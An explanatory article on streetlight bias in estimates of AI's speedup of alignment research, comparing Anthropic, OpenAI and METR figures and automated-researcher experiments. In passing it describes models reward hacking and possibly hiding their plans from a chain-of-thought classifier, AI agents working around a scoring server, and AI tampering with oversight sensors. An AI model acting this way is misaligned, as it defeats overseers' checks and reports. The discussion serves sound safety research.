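# Streetlight bias in estimates of how much AI speeds up alignment research

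## What a speedup estimate measures and how the streetlight bias enters

Alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend, and how to tell whether a given system will. Researchers now use AI for a good part of this work, and AI companies and outside researchers publish estimates of how much it speeds up the research. These estimates matter because AI also speeds up capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. A developer who overestimates the speedup to alignment research may believe that safety work is keeping pace when it is not.

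One reason to distrust speedup estimates is that some parts of research are far easier to time and score than others. It is much easier to check whether a program runs or a benchmark score has risen than whether a researcher picked a good problem or reasoned well about an AI system that nobody has built yet. Streetlight bias is the error of measuring only the parts that are easy to measure and treating the result as true of the whole. The published figures may have this bias, but that is a hypothesis.

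### The joke and the error

Streetlight bias is named after a joke in which a policeman helps a drunk look for his keys under a streetlight. After a few minutes, the policeman asks if he is sure he dropped them here. The drunk says he lost them in the park, but he is looking here because this is where the light is.

In an undated Persian version of the story, the folk hero Nasreddin loses a ring in a dark room of his house and searches for it in the yard, where he can see. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the story in print to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. In that version, a man crawls around Copley Square at midnight looking for a $2 bill that he lost on Atlantic Avenue, and the quoted lines don't describe anyone as drunk. Another message in the thread gives a 1932 version from a Boy Scouts of America publication, with a five-dollar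 bill, and a 1945 version from a joke dictionary, with a drunk and a lamppost.

Scholars adopted the joke as a warning about method. Abraham Kaplan, a philosopher who wrote on the social sciences, called it "the principle of the drunkard's search" in 1964. Noam Chomsky told it more sympathetically, to describe how science has to work, with scientists looking where the light is because they have no other choice. The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023), a blog post, shows how both readings can hold. A man deceives himself by searching under the lamp if he knows he lost his wallet in a dark alley, but if he has no idea where he lost it, the lamp is a good place to start, provided he is prepared to try the alley later.

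Someone who wants to know how much AI speeds up research is right to time coding first, because coding is part of research and is easy to time. But it would be a mistake to stop there and report the coding speedup as the speedup for research as a whole.

### What a speedup is

A speedup is the time a fixed piece of work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If a researcher needs ten hours to write and debug a training script alone and four hours with an AI assistant, the speedup is 2.5. A speedup of 1 means the assistant made no difference, and a speedup below 1 means it slowed the work down.

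Most of the difficulty is in keeping the task fixed. The times with and without AI are comparable only if the work produces the same result at the same quality, so somebody has to be able to tell when it is done. Automated tests can check this for a training script, but nobody has such a test for deciding what to study next. If AI saves an hour on that decision, the researcher may have needed that hour to think.

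A speedup also differs from the share of the work that AI does. An assistant that writes nine tenths of a team's code has not made the team ten times faster, because people still have to read the code and do their other work.

### One project from question to conclusion

A hypothetical project, loosely modelled on a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, examines reward hacking, in which a model cheats at a training task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the task asks. Many AI models reason in writing before they answer, in text called the chain of thought. Models sometimes cheat, and occasionally one describes the cheat in its chain of thought. The team wants to know whether penalising these descriptions during training stops the cheating.

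The team first has to choose that question over hundreds of others it could spend the same months on. No test exists for whether it chose the right one, and the team may not find out for years, if ever.

Next, the team designs the experiment by deciding what counts as cheating, which model to train and what to compare it with. A colleague can spot a missing control group in a minute, but two competent reviewers could disagree indefinitely about whether cheating on programming exercises is a good stand-in for the kinds of cheating that would do real harm.

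The next steps are writing the code and running it, which are easy to check. The code either passes its tests or fails them, and a finished training job produces logs and counts. Mistakes still happen, but most leave traces that a person or a program can find.

Suppose a classifier stops finding announcements of cheating in a model's chain of thought, but the model keeps cheating. The counts are solid, but they have several possible explanations. The model may have learned to hide its plans, it may no longer need to write them out, or the classifier may be missing some new phrasing. Further experiments can separate some of these explanations, but someone has to think of the experiments first.

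Finally, the team has to judge what the result implies for models more capable than the one it trained, including whether developers should avoid this kind of training altogether. Nobody can check that judgment until the more capable models exist, and waiting until then defeats the purpose of the research.

So the checkable steps sit in the middle of the project, while the beginning and end depend on judgment. Designing the work and interpreting the results also take a good deal of judgment. Someone measuring speedup will naturally time the checkable steps.

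### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, described this difference in 2024 as a spectrum from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, develops the idea further. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Crisp tasks can more plainly be called verifiable, because a test, a score or a proof can settle whether the work succeeded. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and competent experts may disagree about the output.

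Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People easily recognise a bus in a photograph, though nobody can write down an exact rule for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues therefore define a narrower class of hard-to-supervise tasks, which are fuzzy tasks on which human judgment of the output is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists widely accepted it despite a lack of evidence, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity forced them to abandon it. Physics recovered because new experiments kept correcting bad judgment. This correction has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test with confidence.

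When a task is fuzzy but people can judge the results well, a panel of experts can compare work done with and without AI, not knowing which is which, and the resulting speedup estimate is meaningful. Such a panel helps little when the task is hard to supervise, because the judges may miss the same flaws the researcher missed. A researcher could finish in half the time with a worse answer that every judge prefers.

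Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research contains more fuzzy work than capabilities research because its feedback is less direct. A capabilities team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and repeats. An alignment team wants to know whether a model will take harmful actions once people rely on it, but it cannot safely release a dangerous model to find out. It instead measures proxies, such as the model's score on honesty tests or signals from inside the network, and must judge how much they reveal about what the model would do. Bowkis and colleagues consider that judgment hard to supervise, along with steering a body of research and combining many pieces of evidence into an overall safety assessment, which is a judgment of how likely it is that a model is safe to deploy. They worry that errors in this work will go undetected. Speedups on this work are also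 hard to estimate, because there is no agreed point at which to stop timing it.

Verifiable work and fuzzy work are hard to separate, because tasks that look easy to check contain many small judgment calls. The paper's example is automated red teaming, in which an AI system probes another model for bad behaviour. Whoever does it has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read a particular transcript and how to present the findings. Ordinary coding involves similar choices on a smaller scale. Even if all the tests pass, the programmer still has to decide what to log, what to plot and which odd patterns to mention, and those choices can later determine whether the experiment was any good.

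Even a speedup estimate that claims to cover only coding is hard to interpret. The time spent "writing the code" includes both typing and judgment, and the tests at the end check only part of the result. If an AI agent finishes sooner because it spent less time deciding what to log, the estimate still includes the time saved as speedup.

### Carlsmith's three domains

Leike's spectrum sorts tasks, while Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts whole kinds of research by how people evaluate the results.

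In what he calls number-go-up domains, the main question is whether a precise metric improved. His central example is a language model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts internet text. Capabilities research includes a lot of this kind of work, and alignment research includes some too. For example, a team can try to reduce how often a model flatters its users or games its rewards.

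Evaluating normal science involves looser questions, such as whether an experiment was well conducted, whether a hypothesis fits the rest of the data, and what new predictions it makes. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of answering such questions in physics or biology, and he credits experiments, which keep correcting ideas, and formal methods such as mathematical proof. He counts most experimental alignment work as normal science, including the study by Baker and colleagues and one in which Betley and colleagues found that language models became notably misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. He even considers such work unusually well placed among the sciences, because researchers can look inside the models and run experiments at the speed of computers.

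Conceptual research is work that neither experiments nor formal methods can do much to evaluate. People judge it by thinking and arguing, and no later result shows who was right. Philosophy and futurism are the standard examples, and disagreements in them last a very long time. Carlsmith's examples from alignment are the early arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous, such as Nick Bostrom's in 2014, attempts to define agency, accounts of how AI systems might go wrong, and overall safety plans.

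He defines conceptual research by how it can be evaluated, regardless of the kind of thinking that produced it. Einstein's work on relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it falls outside the category because physicists could judge it by its predictions and mathematics. Whether an idea falls in the category can also change over time, because it depends on whether a test is available when someone needs to judge the idea. Some ideas about AI systems that deceive their trainers began as pure argument, and researchers can now test parts of them on real models.

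A commenter on the essay objected that normal science depends on conceptual thinking far more than this sorting suggests. The commenter gave an example from neuroscience, where two experiments measured how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed after release. One gave about 1 millisecond and the other about 10, and repeating the experiments would reproduce both numbers. The commenter argued that the results differed because one method rested on a false assumption about what it was measuring, and that a scientist who trusted only repeatable results would never think to question that assumption.

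The case still counts as normal science under Carlsmith's definition, because experiments can test the suspicion once somebody has voiced it. That seems right, but the commenter also made a point that is harder to answer. People can usually check an idea that an AI system says an analysis has missed, but they have nothing to check when it reports that nothing is missing. So even an estimate that covers a whole experimental project may leave the quality of the judgment in that project unverified.

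### Three claims, each of which can be false

To say that streetlight bias inflates an estimate of the speedup of alignment research is to make three claims:

1. The estimate covers mainly verifiable tasks.
2. AI speeds up verifiable tasks more than it speeds up the rest of the research.
3. The rest of the research limits how fast the whole can go.

The estimate is too high by a serious margin only if all three hold, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

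The method used to make a speedup estimate shows what work it covers. An estimate based on timing entire projects, or on asking researchers about all of their working hours, covers more than coding. It may be wrong for other reasons, such as people misjudging their own time, but not because its coverage is too narrow.

Whether AI helps less with judgment than with code can change from one model to the next. Carlsmith found the leading models of early 2025 decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates. He also points out that conceptual work could be easier to automate than experimental work in one respect, since it doesn't require waiting for experiments to finish. If AI helped more with judgment than with code, an estimate based on coding alone would be too low.

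The remaining work doesn't limit progress if it takes up little of the researchers' time, or if running many experiments can substitute for good taste in choosing which ones to run. People in the field disagree widely on this. In Carlsmith's experience, some regard conceptual alignment research as basically the only kind that matters, and others regard it as basically irrelevant. He assumes that reaching safe superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will require a lot more of it. But he is cautiously optimistic that major advances of the untestable kind aren't needed for the nearer goal of an AI system that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He expects automated experimental work to help automate the rest.

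If he is right about both, the same measured speedup could be roughly correct for the nearer goal but much too high for the further one. Anyone estimating how fast "alignment research" is going therefore needs to specify which goal they mean.

### The charge that the field picks easy problems

Alignment researchers also use "streetlighting" to criticize which problems people choose to work on. John Wentworth makes the best-known version of this criticism in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), where he argues that the large majority of AI safety researchers work on problems because they are easy and neglect the ones on which human survival plausibly depends. This is separate from bias in speedup estimates, because a field could choose its problems well and still time only its coding, or choose them badly and still measure its speed accurately.

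Wentworth takes the charge of streetlight bias as given, referring readers to earlier posts for the case, and focuses on explaining how the bias arose. One explanation is selection. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. She correctly sees that she is making no progress and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, and gets small but tangible results, so he keeps his funding. If this happens across a field, most people end up working on problems that yield results, whether or not those are the problems that matter. Wentworth concedes that under this model the easy problems could be the right ones.

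His other explanation is psychological. Carol notices a deep difficulty, in this case that an AI system might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She sees no way to begin, reflexively turns back to something easier, and justifies the choice afterwards.

The post drew strong disagreement. A later reviewer on the same forum wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensibly prioritising tractable problems, and that he got some checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of newcomers in one large training programme. Another reviewer found the account of streetlighting insightful but doubted that researchers must aim directly at the central problem to do great work.

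Defenders of incremental work point to the history of AI. ChatGPT was a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, which was a scaled-up GPT-2, which was a variant of an existing network design. These modest steps led to systems that seemed impossible in 2014. Defenders grant that alignment researchers may not have time for this approach, since somebody could build superintelligence before a series of modest steps produces a way to align it. But they say that if the hard problems require insights far out of reach, researchers can only start with what they can do and keep checking whether the hard problems are closer to being solvable.

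That reply is reasonable, but it depends heavily on the checking. It proposes starting with what is easy to measure and turning to the rest later, and Carol's reflex, if it is common, is a reason to expect that the second step will never happen. The precedent is also an easier case, because builders of language models could tell from their scores which steps to keep. According to Bowkis and colleagues, alignment research lacks that feedback.

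Problem choice and measurement affect each other. If Wentworth is right, even a perfectly accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up the field's current work would overstate progress on the problem the field exists to solve. AI could also strengthen the selection he describes. If it helps mostly with verifiable tasks, Bob will get his tangible results in a week instead of a few months, while Alice will progress at about the same pace as before.

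## Finding out which tasks a headline figure covers

A headline figure is the single number that a company or an outside evaluator reports for a speedup or a degree of automation. Readers can often tell from the methods and footnotes whether the figure covers mainly verifiable tasks. But AI companies decide what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), calls access to evidence on the automation of AI research "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases".

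There are five questions to put to the people behind any figure:

1. What did they count? It may be lines of code, finished tasks, hours of running time or opinions.
2. In what unit, and against what baseline? "Twice as fast" can mean twice as fast as working without AI, or twice as fast as last year, when people already had AI.
3. Who judged success? A test suite, a colleague, the person who did the work and an AI model all make different mistakes.
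4. Which tasks did they leave out?
5. Did they report safety work separately? If they didn't, the figure describes AI research in general, and applying it to alignment research takes a further step.

A list of what researchers do makes it easier to spot what a figure leaves out. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a 2024 study from the research group Epoch AI, the interviewees' descriptions of their work fell into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Their forecasts of what AI would automate differed widely, but all concentrated on software engineering. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, so it also matters whether safety is reported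 separately.

### Lines of code

*When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay of June 2026, reports that Claude, the company's family of AI models, wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into production at Anthropic in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also said 90% or more, which The Decoder put in its headline, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. Researchers write a lot of throwaway code, so the higher figure may be closer to research and the lower one closer to product engineering. Both figures cover only code. Nobody scored the lines for quality, so a line counts once it has passed review and been merged.

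The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The essay's introduction instead gives the baseline as 2021–2025, which includes a year when output was already climbing. Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of software errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Dividing four years by the time Claude took would give an enormous speedup, but no one was going to spend four years on that job. The fixes are worth having, but they don't show how much sooner the team finished its planned work.

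### Faster training code

Anthropic gives every new model the same task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

This is the best-verified figure in the essay because it was measured with a timer and fixed checks. It is also very narrow. People chose the goal, wrote the checks and supplied the starting code. The ratio compares the running times of two programs, whereas a research speedup would compare a researcher's time with and without AI. Anthropic says in a footnote not to read the ratio as a real-world training speedup, since its size depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The company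 recommends comparing the models with one another and with the human result.

### Judging the next step

Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

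The researcher had gone wrong at every one of those moments, which made them easy to beat. Anthropic acknowledges this, and ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a session contained only these two kinds of moment, and Mythos Preview won 64% of the time at the first kind and 20% at the second, it would beat the researcher more often than not only if the researcher had gone wrong at more than two thirds of the moments.

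Still, the newer model did better on the same moments, which counts against assuming that AI helps only with coding. The test covers choosing what to try next within an investigation that somebody has already chosen. Many such investigations end in something checkable, such as a run that no longer crashes. The same applies to Claude's 76% success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, which a Claude model again judged. Anthropic reports large remaining gaps in choosing goals. Claude agents ran the essay's one alignment project end to end, but people chose the problem and the scoring rubric.

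### The share of research that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It places research and development tasks on a scale designed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no human in the loop). According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, a news report on the post, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large chunks of the work under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

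Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and those models are closely related to the system being assessed. This doesn't necessarily bias the result, but any blind spot the models share would affect both the work and the rating.

An automation level also describes who does the work without measuring how long it takes. Claude could lead a task and take as long as a person would, while a task on which it only collaborates could go ten times faster. The index also depends on how tasks are weighted. If choosing next year's research direction counts as one task among thousands, an index of this kind could pass 90% while humans still make that choice entirely themselves.

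The post does report safety work separately, as a share of compute. During the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, safety took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part that AI drove. These percentages don't measure the pace of the research, and Anthropic cautions that compute is an imperfect measure of safety work because such work can take a lot of time without using much compute.

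### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the tasks must be well defined, the definition excludes much of the fuzzy work. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale or deploy a system.

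OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. The company reports success rates only for tasks on which it could find a ground-truth outcome, and leaves the uncertain ones out of its charts. This is a clear case of streetlight bias, though OpenAI discloses it. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The agents may have needed more or less help on the tasks that OpenAI left out.

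By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents and doesn't show that the agents could replace three researchers for each one employed. The total includes the hours when an agent spends all night on a wrong idea. It also includes work by agents that managers start, because OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher.

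OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by kind of work: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. But token counts are a poor measure of how much AI contributes to planning, because a decision to drop a project fits in one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines.

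OpenAI's post gives no separate figure for alignment. The company argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated alignment researcher. That may turn out to be true, but the post's measurements do not test it.

### Why the figures do not convert into speedups

None of the figures so far measures how much AI speeds up research. Estimating that from them takes extra assumptions, and the estimate depends almost entirely on which ones a person picks.

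Writing 80% of the lines with Claude would make coding five times as fast only if people would otherwise have written the same lines, all lines take equally long to write, and directing and reviewing Claude takes no time. If checking Claude's lines takes as long as writing them would have, Claude doesn't speed up work on those lines.

Growth in code output looks more promising. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate from Anthropic's code figures how much its researchers gain from AI. He was giving his own opinion, and says others at METR disagree. One reader of his post spelled out the assumptions behind a strict version of the argument: coding took half of people's time before AI, every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and nobody writes code that the research doesn't need. Under these assumptions, even if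 coding took no time, people could do at most twice as much of the other work, so they would write at most twice as much code.

An eightfold rise in code breaks at least one of those assumptions, but we can't tell which from the code count alone. If coding used to take seven eighths of the time, research could now be up to eight times as fast, but if people are writing plenty of code they once wouldn't have bothered with, it might be hardly any faster.

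The 52x ratio is even harder to convert into a researcher's working time, because that would require knowing how long a person would take to reach 52x, and Anthropic gives a human time only for 4x. A person might never reach 52x.

METR's task horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, with length measured by METR's estimate of how long skilled people would need. The horizon was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Mythos Preview. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR concentrates on software engineering because success criteria are clear and agents can check their own work. METR also publishes a horizon for 80% reliability, which is always much shorter.

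To work out how much time AI saves from a 16-hour horizon, one would also need to know how long the model itself takes, how long it takes to find out which half of the attempts failed, and what share of real research resembles the test tasks. Finding the failures may take seconds for a program with good tests, but for an argument about how a future AI system might deceive its developers, it could take longer than writing the argument.

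### What researchers believe about their own speed

Asking researchers avoids the narrow coverage, because they can consider their whole week, including bad ideas and meetings. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless. That condition excludes work like the 800 fixes. But each respondent had to decide what "output" means and then judge their own. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and cites METR's research on how developers overestimate their gains from AI.

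METR ran the best-known test of such estimates in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. This means they thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when the measured figure was about 0.84.

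The 0.84 figure comes from ordinary software work done with early-2025 tools, so it is no guide to how much AI helps researchers now. The gap between the estimated and measured speedup is more useful today, because it shows that people got the direction of the effect wrong even when they had just done the work.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) discusses data that METR collected later in 2025. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, though for both groups the margin of error included no gain. METR put little weight on these numbers because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks on which they expected it to help. The true gain was therefore probably larger. A randomised trial needs people who are willing to work without AI some of the time, and they become harder to find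 as AI becomes more useful.

In May 2026 METR reviewed a different Anthropic survey, on how staff used the company's models. Anthropic had cited it in its February 2026 Risk Report as part of a case that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR found that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, and gave four reasons:

- The sample was too small.
- The questions were not granular enough. METR asked for finer response options, since coarse ones can hide a large change.
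- The framing of the survey needed changing.
- METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions, meaning answers that match reality on average.

Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative, an error that matters more in a small sample. METR agreed with the company's conclusion about risk, but on other grounds, including its own evaluations of the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's case relied substantially on non-public evidence and only summarized the survey's results, so outsiders can't easily repeat METR's check.

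The March poll avoids some of these problems, because it had a respectable sample of 130 and asked for a multiple, which is precise enough. Calibration remains a problem, and it may be getting worse. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October 2026, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier. These were informal polls on the company's internal chat. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered them very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain is not the same as a faster company.

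### Anthropic's pace as METR measured it

METR came across those polls during an eleven-week stay at Anthropic, which led to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff interviewed about 15 people, saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, and worked with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its overall judgment was also that progress on "well-specified tasks" was about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards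 Potential RSI in 2027*.

This is the strongest public evidence that AI development at one company has sped up, because it is based on results and outsiders did the analysis. It is still subject to streetlight bias. METR warns, as Infobae reports, that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

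METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If we split the increase by simple subtraction, AI alone would bring the rate to about 1.7 times the old one.

The 1.9 and the staff's 12 have different baselines, so the gap between them doesn't show that the staff exaggerate sixfold. The staff compared themselves with how they would have done without AI. METR compared the company with its own past, from March 2024 to October 2025, when researchers were already using AI. Both figures could be accurate, because doubling the rate at which models improve may take much more than twice the work.

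Company figures can also be too low. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speedup from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that the company thought it plausible that the speedup had passed that mark. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

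Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

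### The figures side by side

No figure in the table measures how much AI speeds up alignment research. The staff poll covers the widest range of tasks but has the least reliable judge.

| Figure | Unit | Judge | Tasks covered | Tasks left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% of merged code (Anthropic, May 2026) | Share of lines merged into production | Whoever reviewed and merged the code | Writing production code | Choosing questions, designing experiments, interpreting results |
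| About 3x to about 52x (Anthropic, 2025–2026) | Ratio of two programs' running times | Timer and correctness checks | Optimising code that trains a small model | Choosing the goal and the checks |
| 51% to 64% (Anthropic, 2025–2026) | Share of comparisons that the model won | A Claude model that saw how the session ended | The next step after a researcher's wrong turn | Strong human decisions (about 20% in a separate test), choice of problem |
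| Median of about 4x (Anthropic, March 2026) | Output with AI divided by output without it | The staff themselves | All work on projects they would have done anyway | Projects they took up only because of AI |
| 26% of the work (Raj, August 2026) | Share of research and development at level AL4 | Anthropic's own models | The areas of AI research and development that Anthropic rated | Time saved and quality of the results |
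| Automated research intern (OpenAI, September 2026) | A milestone, reached or not | OpenAI | Well-defined tasks of up to a few days | Setting priorities, judging which results to pursue |
| Over half needed human help (OpenAI, 2026) | Share of successful 4–8 hour tasks | An AI classifier | Tasks with a known outcome | Tasks whose outcome stayed uncertain |
| At least 16 hours for Mythos Preview (METR, via Anthropic) | Human working time for tasks that the model completes half the time | Clear success criteria for each task | Mainly software engineering | Fuzzy tasks |
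| 0.84 measured, 1.25 felt (METR, 2025) | Speedup | Recorded time, then the developers' own estimates | Software tasks in familiar projects | Research, and any later AI tools |
| 1.9x (METR, October 2026) | Growth rate of a benchmark index against its earlier rate | Benchmark scoring | Well-specified tasks | Tasks that are hard to verify, alignment research |

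## Reading the experiments in which AI agents do alignment research

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 measure how well AI does alignment research. In both, researchers built automated alignment researchers (AARs), which are AI agents that propose methods, run experiments and analyse the results by themselves. The agents scored higher than the human researchers in both studies, but both teams had deliberately chosen problems that a program can score. The results are good evidence of what agents can do on such problems, but they don't measure a speedup because neither study timed people and agents on the same work.

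### Learning from a weak teacher

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. To imitate this, researchers have a weak model label training examples, with many mistakes, and train a stronger model on the labels. They look for training methods that make the strong model much better than the weak one. In this experiment, the weak model had half a billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) and the strong model had four billion. The models' main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

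The score for this problem is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the answers right, and the student would get 80% right if it learned from correct labels. If the student reaches 64.6% after learning from the teacher, it has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, for a PGR of 0.23. If it reaches 79.4%, the PGR is 0.97.

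The accuracies in this example are invented, but the two PGRs are the study's main results. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best one reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days. They used a total of 800 hours of agent time, which cost about $18,000.

The agents shared a forum and a store of code, and a server returned the PGR of any predictions they submitted. They also had the authors' code for the older methods. The authors gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data, but prescribed no procedure. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score instead of four times.

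The agents did more than adjust settings. One method keeps only the half of the training examples whose labels best fit the way the strong model already groups similar examples. It reached a PGR of 0.75, and the authors describe it as "alien". Agents also succeeded in several directions the authors had expected to fail.

### Why "4x" is not a speedup

Jengar (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* that Claude is roughly four times as effective as humans at alignment research. This number is a ratio of scores (0.97 / 0.23 ≈ 4.2), not of times.

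Even as a comparison of quality, the ratio depends on how the score is expressed. In the example above, the student's accuracy rises from 64.6% to 79.4%, a factor of 1.2. The remaining fraction of the gap falls from 0.77 to 0.03, a factor of 26. Someone could report the same experiment as 1.2x, 4x or 26x.

As with Anthropic's 52x for training code, we can't convert the scores into a speedup without knowing how long people would have needed to get the same results. The two authors might never have reached 0.97 by tuning those four methods. The agents had a broader assignment, since they could invent new methods, and they started with the authors' code.

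The hours worked don't show a speedup either. Two people working seven eight-hour days would put in 112 hours, far fewer than the agents' 800. The agents finished in five days because nine of them worked in parallel, day and night. That produces the result sooner, but it doesn't mean the agents did the same work in fewer hours.

The 800 hours also don't include human work. The researchers chose the problem, put substantial effort into building datasets that would resist shortcuts, and patched the scoring when agents found ways around it. But they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. A proper estimate would count all of these hours.

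Some press accounts also mistake the PGR for a success rate. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* reports that the agents solved an open safety problem with 97% success, against 23% for people. A PGR of 0.97 means that the best method closed 97% of the gap between two particular models, not that 97% of attempts succeeded.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

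A training method is of little use if it works only on the data where the agents found it, so Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' best methods from the chat task on maths and coding, where the model has to judge whether a solution is correct. They could retune the settings but not change the methods.

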